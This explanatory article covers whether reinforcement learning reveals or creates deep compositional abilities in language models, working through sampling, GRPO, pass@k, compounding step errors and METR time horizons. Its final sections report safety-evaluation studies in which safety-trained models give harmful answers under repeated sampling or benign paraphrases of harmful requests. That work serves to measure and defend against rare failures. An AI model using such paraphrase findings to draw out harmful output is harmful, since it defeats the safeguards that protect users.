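# Combinatorial explosion and whether deep compositions are latent in or absent from a language model

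## Sampling from a language model and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

A large language model can often carry out every step of a task and still fail at the whole. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, sometimes makes it succeed routinely at such tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this training brings out an ability the model already had or gives it a new one. The answer matters to anyone who tests a model and wants to know what it could do after further training.

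Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied a small case of the problem by teaching an openly available model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25 functions that transform strings. The functions had meaningless names so that the model could not guess what they did. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters, turning "aabbc" into "abc", and func_15 puts brackets around every character, turning "abc" into "«a»«b»«c»". After training on single functions only, the model answered about 90% of single-function questions correctly. It stayed below 25% on nested questions such as func_15(func_16("aabbc")), where one function is applied to the output of the other, and scored close to zero with three to six functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, from the same starting point, raised accuracy to around 30% at three functions and to a few per cent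 at five.

Each function here is a primitive, a step the model can already perform on its own often enough to be useful. A nested question is a composition, and its depth is the number of primitives it chains together. "Base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under study, even if earlier training has already shaped it, as it had here.

### From token probabilities to an answer

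A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers.

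A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the highest-scoring tokens. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. For example, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1. At 0.5 the first rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) used greedy decoding to make its evaluations reproducible, but also had to fix the batch size, because the software gave different outputs for the same input when the batch size changed. Greedy decoding produces only one text per question, so a model that answers a question correctly in 40% of random draws may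 get it wrong every time under greedy decoding.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite text that the generation rules permit, including every correct solution to every problem, also has a probability above zero. Some decoding settings cut off the least likely tokens, which can make a text's probability exactly zero. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's chance of success only relative to a stated decoding protocol.

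Most of the texts discussed here contain a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written out before the final answer. In the string example, the model would first write "abc" and then bracket it. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its intermediate result instead of producing the final string in one step. Many different chains of thought lead to the same right answer, so the probability P that one sampled attempt at a given problem is correct is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in that answer. A checker that tests only the final answer also counts texts that reach it by faulty reasoning.

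### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such run on DeepSeek-V3 Base. Each training step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at temperature 1. A program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran submitted code against test cases. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required layout. The update then raised the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowered the probability of those in failed ones, and the next step sampled new attempts from the updated model. Over the run, average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American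 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The usual algorithm for such training, and the one Guo and colleagues used, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores each attempt against the others at the same question. If the i-th attempt earns reward r_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its "advantage" is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

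The advantage determines whether the update makes an attempt's tokens more or less likely, and how strongly. In a group of 16 with 4 successes, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. With a single success, that attempt gets +3.87. With no successes, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that such a group contributes nothing to the update, because every term in its contribution is multiplied by zero. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update for a group of G attempts with c successes points from the failures towards the successes, with a coefficient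 of √(c(G − c))/G. This coefficient is zero when all attempts succeed or all fail, and largest when half succeed.

Even one success in a group of 16 therefore has a large effect, with a coefficient of 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5. But if P is 0.24%, only about one group in 26 contains a success, and if P is one in a million, one group in 62,500 does. Guo and colleagues' run passed through its question set 1.6 times, or about 26 attempts per question. A model trained on such a schedule can hardly improve on a one-in-a-million problem by sampling its solution. Any improvement has to come from training on other problems. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that rewards success on an easier problem also changes the probabilities on the harder one.

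*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems on which groups of attempts almost never contain a success. On its hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, across training checkpoints, a higher share of problems with no correct attempt correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). Weaker checkpoints would have more such problems anyway, so the correlation alone does not show that the missing signal caused the poor results.

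A group with identical rewards can still change the model in two ways. First, many GRPO set-ups include a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts on such a group, though it carries no information about the right answer. Second, the scoring rule can be changed. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) gives every success +1 and every failure −1 regardless of the rest of the group, so a group of failures makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts. On average, this raises the chance of at least one success per group. But the average update depends on the gradient of P, which is roughly proportional to P, so for a very rare behaviour the average push towards the right answer is also very small.

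Rejection fine-tuning is the simpler alternative. The trainer samples attempts, discards the wrong ones, and trains the model to imitate the rest token by token, as if they were human-written examples. Training does not directly lower the probability of the failed attempts, and the model typically learns from a fixed batch before a new one is sampled. Yuan and colleagues used this method to teach the model the 25 functions initially. They included each function's definition in the prompt while collecting correct answers, then deleted it before training on those answers, so the model learned to apply each function from its name alone. Without such help, rejection fine-tuning needs a first success as much as GRPO does, because the model has nothing to imitate until one appears.

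### Success over many attempts

The standard measure of what a model can reach by repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. For one problem the formula follows in two steps. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − P, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − P)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

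pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k.

| P (one attempt) | k = 16 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 2% | 28% | 92% | ~100% |
| 0.24% | 3.8% | 27% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.13% | 1.0% |

The sampling budget is the number of attempts that a study or a user can make at each problem, and a model's coverage is the share of problems it solves at least once within that budget. If P is 0.24% for a problem, the same model is unlikely to solve it in 16 attempts but likely to solve it in 1,024.

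The formula applies to individual problems and can give wrong results when used on averages. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate and its pass@10 are both 50%, but putting that average into the formula gives 99.9%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the standard estimator, shows that using the observed success rate in the formula consistently underestimates pass@k. The standard estimator uses n attempts, with n at least k, of which c are correct. It calculates the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain at least one correct attempt, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in four attempts, it gives a pass@2 of 50%, compared with 44% from the original formula. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the attempts must be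 independent draws from the model, and criticises counting the test cases run on a single program as separate attempts.

A long run of failures is unlikely if P is large. The largest P that gives k failures in a row with a probability of at least 5% solves (1 − P)^k = 0.05, and it is slightly below 3/k. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on P at about 3/k when all k attempts fail. The bound is about 2.3% after 128 failures and, as Wu and colleagues calculate, about 0.037% after 8,192. It shrinks as the number of attempts grows but never reaches zero. It also applies to only one problem at a time. Among 1,000 problems that each have a P of 2.3%, about 50 would show no success in 128 attempts by chance.

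### Sharpening or a new ability

Suppose a base model fails a problem in all 128 attempts, and after RLVR it succeeds in half of them. On the first reading, the base model could already produce correct solutions, but very rarely, and training made them more likely. Base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get a very large number of attempts, which supports this reading. Guo and colleagues similarly write of "unlocking" a potential that pretrained models inherently have, though the same article also describes new reasoning capabilities emerging.

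Wu and colleagues model sharpening as an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct text by the same factor and scales down the incorrect texts to compensate. If P starts at 10%, a factor of five raises it to 50%, and the correct solutions keep their relative proportions. A factor of 500,000 would raise P from one in a million to the same 50%. Because the softmax keeps every permitted text above zero, a large enough factor can account for any rise in P, which makes sharpening in this loose sense nearly impossible to refute. Real training also departs from the ideal, since it can favour some correct solutions over others and can raise P on problems that never earned a reward.

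On the other reading, the trained model has an ability that the base model lacked. Yuan and colleagues define new skills as strategies that let a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining what it can already do. They count a problem as unsolvable if the model fails in about 1,000 attempts, reasoning that any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts. At depth three, the base model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread the structure in most of the rest. These failures look more like a missing procedure than bad luck in applying a known one.

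Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, take the same side with a stricter definition, under which a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling is "fundamentally devoid of the corresponding capability". In practice, they count a problem as beyond the model if P is below 2.3%, the rule-of-three bound for 128 attempts. Their own example shows how much this classification depends on the cutoff. A chain of five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, succeeds about 0.24% of the time, which they describe as yielding no success in 128 attempts. By the formula above, such a problem would have at least one success in 27% of runs of 128 attempts and in 92% of runs of 1,024.

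Wang and colleagues hold that training produces the new capability by making each step more reliable, and they grant that it may add no new knowledge. Someone who favours the first reading could accept that account and call it sharpening, so part of the dispute is about words. But it is also hard to decide whether a very improbable behaviour is latent in the base model or absent from it. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts and a chain of twenty about once in 29 billion. The probability falls exponentially with depth but never reaches zero.

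## How success probabilities multiply along a chain of steps

Multiplying 30% by itself ten times is a shortcut. It gives the right result only if a step succeeds equally often wherever it stands in the chain and whatever came before it. The exact rule needs no such assumption. Let C_i be the event that the model gets step i right. The probability of C_2 given C_1, written P(C_2 | C_1), is by definition P(C_1 and C_2) divided by P(C_1). Multiplying both sides by P(C_1) gives the chance that both steps are right, and repeating the move adds one factor per step:

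P(all n steps right) = P(C_1) × P(C_2 | C_1) × P(C_3 | C_1, C_2) × … × P(C_n | C_1, …, C_(n−1)).

The probability that a model gets every step of a chain right is the product of its success rates on the steps, where each rate after the first counts only attempts with no mistake so far. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model and any task. The model's success rate on a step within the chain can differ from its success rate on the same step alone, which is what a test of primitives measures.

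Two assumptions turn the exact product into p^n. One is independence: getting earlier steps right does not change the chance of getting the next one right. The other is that every step has the same success probability p. Under both, the chance of a flawless chain looks like this:

| p (one step) | depth 10 | depth 50 | depth 100 | depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 7 in ten billion |
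| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

At depth 100, raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.9 to 0.99 makes success about 14,000 times more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve p^H = s for H, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, which gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, H is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy but makes the feasible chain ten times longer. Wang and colleagues call the decay in success with chain length a "multiplicative barrier". In their synthetic algebra tasks, the product of step accuracies correlated strongly with accuracy on whole chains.

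### Carrying out a plan and finding one

In Yuan and colleagues' string questions, the prompt specifies which functions to apply and in what order, so the model can fail only by misreading the plan or carrying it out incorrectly. Someone proving a theorem or debugging a program also has to find the plan. With b choices at each of n steps, there are b^n possible plans. Suppose the model saw only a starting string and a final string, and had to find a sequence of five functions, chosen from 25 with repeats allowed, that turns one into the other. There would be 25^5, or about 9.8 million, candidate sequences. If only one of them worked, a model guessing at random would need about that many attempts on average, even if it applied every function correctly.

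A trained model picks a suitable option at each step with some probability q, given that its earlier steps were sound. Because it does not guess at random, b^n can greatly exaggerate the difficulty. Under the same simplifying assumptions, the chance of both finding and executing the plan is (qp)^n. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, this is 0.3% at depth 50, compared with 61% for a model given the plan in its prompt. If the task has several workable plans, their probabilities add up.

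Missing plans and errors in execution call for different remedies, but a score on the final answer does not distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason, and they point to puzzles on which a model follows the correct plan for many steps before making an error. This is good evidence against a missing plan in those cases, but it does not apply to tasks in which the model never starts on a workable plan.

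### How dependence between steps changes the result

Independence can fail badly in the model's favour. Suppose that in 1% of samples a model happens to start in a careful style, writing out and checking each line, and then gets each step right with probability 0.99. In the other 99% it rushes, and each step succeeds with probability 0.5. Averaged over samples, a step succeeds about 50.5% of the time, and 0.505^50 is about 10^−15. But the true success rate at depth 50 is

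0.01 × 0.99^50 + 0.99 × 0.5^50 ≈ 0.006.

Multiplying the average rates gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of about four trillion. The chain rule gives the correct figure because each of its factors is the success rate among samples that got every earlier step right. Among samples whose first ten steps are correct, about 90% are careful ones, so the eleventh step succeeds 94% of the time. By the twenty-first step, the rate has reached 99%.

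If the style lasts for the whole attempt and steps are independent within it, multiplying average step rates never overestimates the success rate of a mixture like this one, because the average of p^n is never lower than the n-th power of the average p. This matters for reinforcement learning because, at a success rate of 0.006, a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 9% of the time, which gives GRPO something to reinforce. Training that only made the model use the careful style every time would raise success at depth 50 from 0.6% to 61%. A tester who multiplied average step rates would have concluded that no sampling budget was large enough to find the same composition.

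Dependence between steps can also lower a model's chance of success. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the openly available model Qwen3-8B chains of small calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Every 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model got these same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A follow-up experiment traced most of the drop to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens.

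The model did even worse on the second half of the long task. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be the square of the chance of completing the first 24. Zhao squared each problem's first-half success rate in the 48-step runs, and the result was on average about 50 percentage points higher than the actual success rate for the full chain. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of short tasks. This suggests that success rates on isolated primitives or short chains can overstate how well a model does on long chains. A tester therefore can't treat p^n as a lower or an upper bound on the true rate without knowing how the steps depend on one another.

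### Recovering from errors, and errors that lead to more errors

Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the chance of a flawless chain, so it counts any attempt with a mistake as a failure. In many tasks that is nearly true. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data structures such as search trees, in which a misplaced value can corrupt every later operation. As the problems grew, accuracy fell much more sharply for chains of operations than for single ones. But a model that writes out its work may notice a mistake and fix it, and the attempt then counts as correct if only the final answer is checked.

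A short recurrence shows how much this matters. Let s_n be the probability that the intermediate result is right after n steps. Each step spoils a right result with probability ε, and turns a wrong result into a right one with probability c. Then

s_n = (1 − ε)s_(n−1) + c(1 − s_(n−1)).

As n grows, s_n approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. With an error rate ε of 10% and a recovery rate c of 5%, a model has the right result at depth 100 about a third of the time, compared with 0.003% of the time without recovery. With a recovery rate of 1%, it is still right 9% of the time.

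Dziri and colleagues used this relation in *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, handle problems with many dependent steps. Their c is an upper limit on the probability of accidental recovery, in which a step applied to a wrong input happens to give the right output. They also prove that if the probability of accidental recovery shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, the probability of failure approaches 1 exponentially. They call their examples stylised and confine the analysis to "out-of-the-box transformers". Accidental recovery is rare when a step has thousands of possible outputs, but nothing in the arithmetic requires the success rate of deliberate checking to shrink as the problem grows.

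The best-known version of the argument comes from a debate in March 2023, when the computer scientist Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it, and LeCun argued that small errors compound as the text grows. Sinha and colleagues' formula assumes a constant, independent error rate and no self-correction, and they trace these assumptions to his argument. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts.

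However, tokens are a poor unit for this calculation. Qwen3-8B wrote about 144 tokens for each step of the 24-step arithmetic chains, and a model can use some of them to restate, check and correct its work as well as to advance. More importantly, the argument holds only if the error rate stays above some fixed level, and generating text token by token does not determine that level. The chance of success decays exponentially whether a model makes one error per hundred steps or one per ten thousand, but the lower rate makes much longer chains practical.

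Sinha and colleagues measured the decay on a task simple enough to rule out missing knowledge or poor planning as the cause. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All the models except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. When the models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant p did not hold.

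To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value in the smaller models, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed near perfect. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, including in the largest models. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models also could not see their earlier reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, since deleting the history helped ordinary models as well.

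The probability of a flawless chain is the product of each step's probability of being correct, given that every earlier step was correct. A drop in accuracy at later steps therefore lowers this probability only if it occurs even when there have been no earlier errors. Errors that lead to further errors don't affect it, but they do lower the average accuracy of later steps, because that average includes attempts that have already gone wrong. Multiplying those averages would therefore underestimate the probability of a flawless chain. Such errors also make recovery less likely, which matters when a checker accepts any route to the right final answer.

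Models completed much longer chains when they were allowed to reason. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of additions a model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The number of additions overstates the depth of the computation, because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate batches. The result still shows that an autoregressive model can get its effective error rate low enough for chains of thousands of simple steps.

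### Tasks measured in human time

Realistic tasks rarely come with a count of steps, so the evaluation organisation METR measures task length by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this approach, observing that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success.

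Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a simple rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This is p^n with minutes as the steps. If T50 is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T50), so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The rule predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

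In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale and k the shape. A k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a k below 1 means a rate that falls with time. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. At k = 0.6, an agent would complete tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. On short tasks, it would succeed less often than a constant rate predicts. How much less often is uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

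Zhao proved that curves of this shape can arise when every task has a constant failure rate and the rates differ between tasks, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to the original essay. As tasks get longer, more of the remaining successes come from tasks that are easy for their length, so the average failure rate appears to fall. Easy and hard tasks have the same effect here as the careful and rushed styles did earlier. The curve therefore does not show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

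METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such a mixture for an agent built on GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task of that length, and raising the average success rate to a power would misjudge most of the individual tasks.

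Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the explanations. Two runs would both succeed 25% of the time if every task of a given length had a 50% chance of success, but 50% of the time if half the tasks always succeeded and half never did. Using this agreement between runs, Zhao found signs that failure rates rise within a task for all five leading models in METR's older data and nine of ten in its newer data. But the result disappeared for all ten when the newer data included only tasks that METR had timed with human testers. The method also assumes that the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task, an assumption that failed in the arithmetic experiment. It is still unclear whether agents' failure rates rise or fall as they work.

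The horizons have grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take humans eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks are long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It presented new evaluations in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially,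 while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment.

This growth is compatible with compounding errors. Under Ord's original rule, when the horizon rises from 59 minutes to 12 hours, the failure rate per human minute drops from about 1.2% to 0.1%. Success on an eight-hour task then rises from 0.4% to 63%, or to between 35% and 92% given the interval around the 12 hours. A steady fall in its error rate can thus take an agent from almost never finishing a day's work to usually finishing it. The figures do not show how much of that fall came from reinforcement learning, since successive models also differ in their pretraining and the tools around them.

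The time a task takes humans is also an uneven proxy for its depth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR also notes that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because each can be solved without the others.

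### Equal success rates with different causes

When its factors are measured correctly, the product shows how rare a composition of a given depth is under one sampling distribution, which is set by the model, the prompt and the temperature. Changing any of these can change the result. When Sinha and colleagues made models answer without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in a turn, and the same kind of model did significantly better once it could write out its steps.

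We can't tell why success is rare from the success rate at a single depth. At depth 50, the model that works carefully in 1% of samples succeeds about 0.6% of the time, and so does a model that has a 0.903 probability of getting each step right in every sample. Training the first model only requires making its careful way of working more common. Training the second requires making every step more reliable, because no way of working already present in its samples is reliable enough. At depth 100, the first succeeds about 0.4% of the time and the second about 0.004%, so a thousand attempts by each would almost certainly include a success from the first and probably none from the second.

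## Why the probability of one text does not show whether a behaviour is latent

The success rates calculated so far cover every wording in which a model might get a task right. We can also compute the probability of one particular text, such as a worked solution from a textbook, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model. The result is tiny for every long answer, even those of a model that never fails, so it doesn't measure how far a model is from an ability.

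Suppose a model gives each token it writes a probability of one half, which is one bit of uncertainty per token. A 500-token answer then has probability 2^−500, or about 3 × 10^−151. The uncertainty may concern only the wording, for example whether a line begins with "so" or "hence". If all 2^500 possible answers are correct, the model succeeds every time, even though it will almost certainly never write a particular answer picked in advance.

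A trained reasoning model can become less predictable in its wording while becoming more predictable in its final answers. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question on mathematics benchmarks from ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and unusually long RLVR training, and from its base model. They measured entropy, which is zero when an outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. Entropy per token was 0.44 in the base model and 0.52 in ProRL, while entropy over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. ProRL's answers averaged 6,479 tokens, so if the entropies are in natural units, the exact text of a typical answer had a probability of very roughly 10^−1,500, even though about two in three answers were correct.

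### Adding up the texts that count

The dispute over reinforcement learning concerns the behaviour probability, which is the summed probability of all the texts that count as doing the thing in question. For a prompt x and possible answers y, it is

P(behaviour | x) = Σ_y c(y) × p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the text probability, and c(y) is 1 if the text counts and 0 if it does not. For a problem with a checkable answer, this is the single-attempt success probability P. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to any measurable feature of a text. One of their examples is how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

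The choice of c can change the sum a great deal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Their least computationally demanding measure was the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, but as they point out, it misses the same instructions in a different word order. They also sampled whole answers and counted those containing a keyword that indicated such instructions. This is closer to what they wanted to measure, but takes far more computation. The choice of threshold also matters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, scored stories with a toxicity classifier. When they lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, the probability of a toxic story rose from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4, with the same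 model and prompt.

Comparisons between a base model and its trained version are especially sensitive to c, because training also teaches the model what the checker accepts. Wu and colleagues encountered this problem with Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles with automatic checkers. The base model would write a palindrome with spaces between the letters, or answer "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the expected answer was only the right-hand side. ProRL had trained on such puzzles and generally used the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and widened the rules for extracting answers. Without these changes, part of the measured gain would have come from formatting.

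A lenient checker creates the opposite problem. If it accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 56% chance of being credited with at least one success in 8,192 attempts. For compositions, researchers must also decide whether a right answer counts when the written steps are wrong or missing. The narrower the definition of success, the easier it is to call the composition absent from the base model rather than latent. The definition therefore needs to be the same for both models, and preferably settled before anyone sees the results.

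### Equal probabilities, opposite results

Even the behaviour probability does not show how a model distributes probability among the wrong tokens. In a task of 50 one-token steps with only one right token at each step, only one text is correct, so the text probability and the behaviour probability are equal. Two models that give the right token a probability of 0.4 at every step will each complete the task with probability 0.4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^−20. At each step, the first model spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over six wrong tokens, while the second puts it all on one.

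Under greedy decoding, the model with six weak rivals succeeds every time and the model with one strong rival fails every time. Lowering the temperature shows the same split by degrees. Since a temperature of T amounts to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, the chance of completing all 50 steps becomes:

| Temperature | Six rivals at 0.1 each | One rival at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
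| 1 | 1.3 × 10^−20 | 1.3 × 10^−20 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 × 10^−7 | 2.5 × 10^−26 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 7 × 10^−40 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | approaching 0 |

The two models differ in how the right text ranks among the alternatives. With six weak rivals, it is the most probable of about 10^42 possible texts, and with one strong rival, it is the least probable of about 10^15. A trainer who sampled at temperature 1 would see no successes from either model. At temperature 0.25, the model with weak rivals would succeed in almost a third of its attempts, giving GRPO plenty to reinforce. It is reasonable to call the composition latent in that model, since lowering the temperature brings it out without changing the weights. Researchers look for cases like this by sharpening a model's distribution during decoding.

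Greedy decoding produces the right text only if the right token ranks first at every step. If it ranks first at 49 steps and a close second at one, greedy decoding always fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Greedy decoding alone would have suggested that the two models were equally safe and that most of these behaviours were absent.

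### Every figure depends on a context

The formula for the behaviour probability contains the prompt x, and changing x can change the result by many orders of magnitude. The effect of a given first line is easy to work out, because a model that writes from left to right treats words supplied at the start of its answer exactly as if it had written them. If a is such an opening, then

P(success | a) = P(success and a) / P(a) ≤ P(success) / P(a).

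An opening that the model would write by itself once in 1,000 attempts can therefore make success at most 1,000 times more likely. It reaches that limit when every successful attempt begins that way. The careful working style that appeared in 1% of samples was close to this case, because nearly all the successes at depth 50 used it.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the effect on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24. They grouped all the valid solutions by their first number and operation, and split the chance of reaching a solution into the chance of starting that way and the chance of finishing from there. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B completed a solution of a designated type in 1.8% of unaided attempts. When given only an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", it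 did so in 21.2% of attempts, up from 11.3% at an earlier stage of training. The model had become better at finishing these solutions, and its low unaided rate came largely from not starting them. This result concerns a trained model that had narrowed its choices, but a base model's rare successes can have the same cause.

Plain rewording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each harmful request. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 gave a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10^−12. The highest estimate for a paraphrase was 1.5 × 10^−3, about 300 million times higher. The exact ratio is unreliable, because it uses the most extreme of 25 results and nobody can check a probability near 10^−12 by direct sampling. But at the higher probability, the model would give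 a harmful answer every few hundred samples, and a tester who used only the original wording would have seen no sign of this.

A probability of one in a million can also refer to prompts instead of samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding, so each prompt has one answer, and draw prompts at random from a distribution they construct. They treat this probability as a property of the model and the distribution together, and their estimates varied substantially between distributions. If a model reliably shows a behaviour on one prompt in a million, anyone who has that prompt can get the behaviour straight away, which isn't possible if the model shows it in only one in a million samples whatever the prompt.

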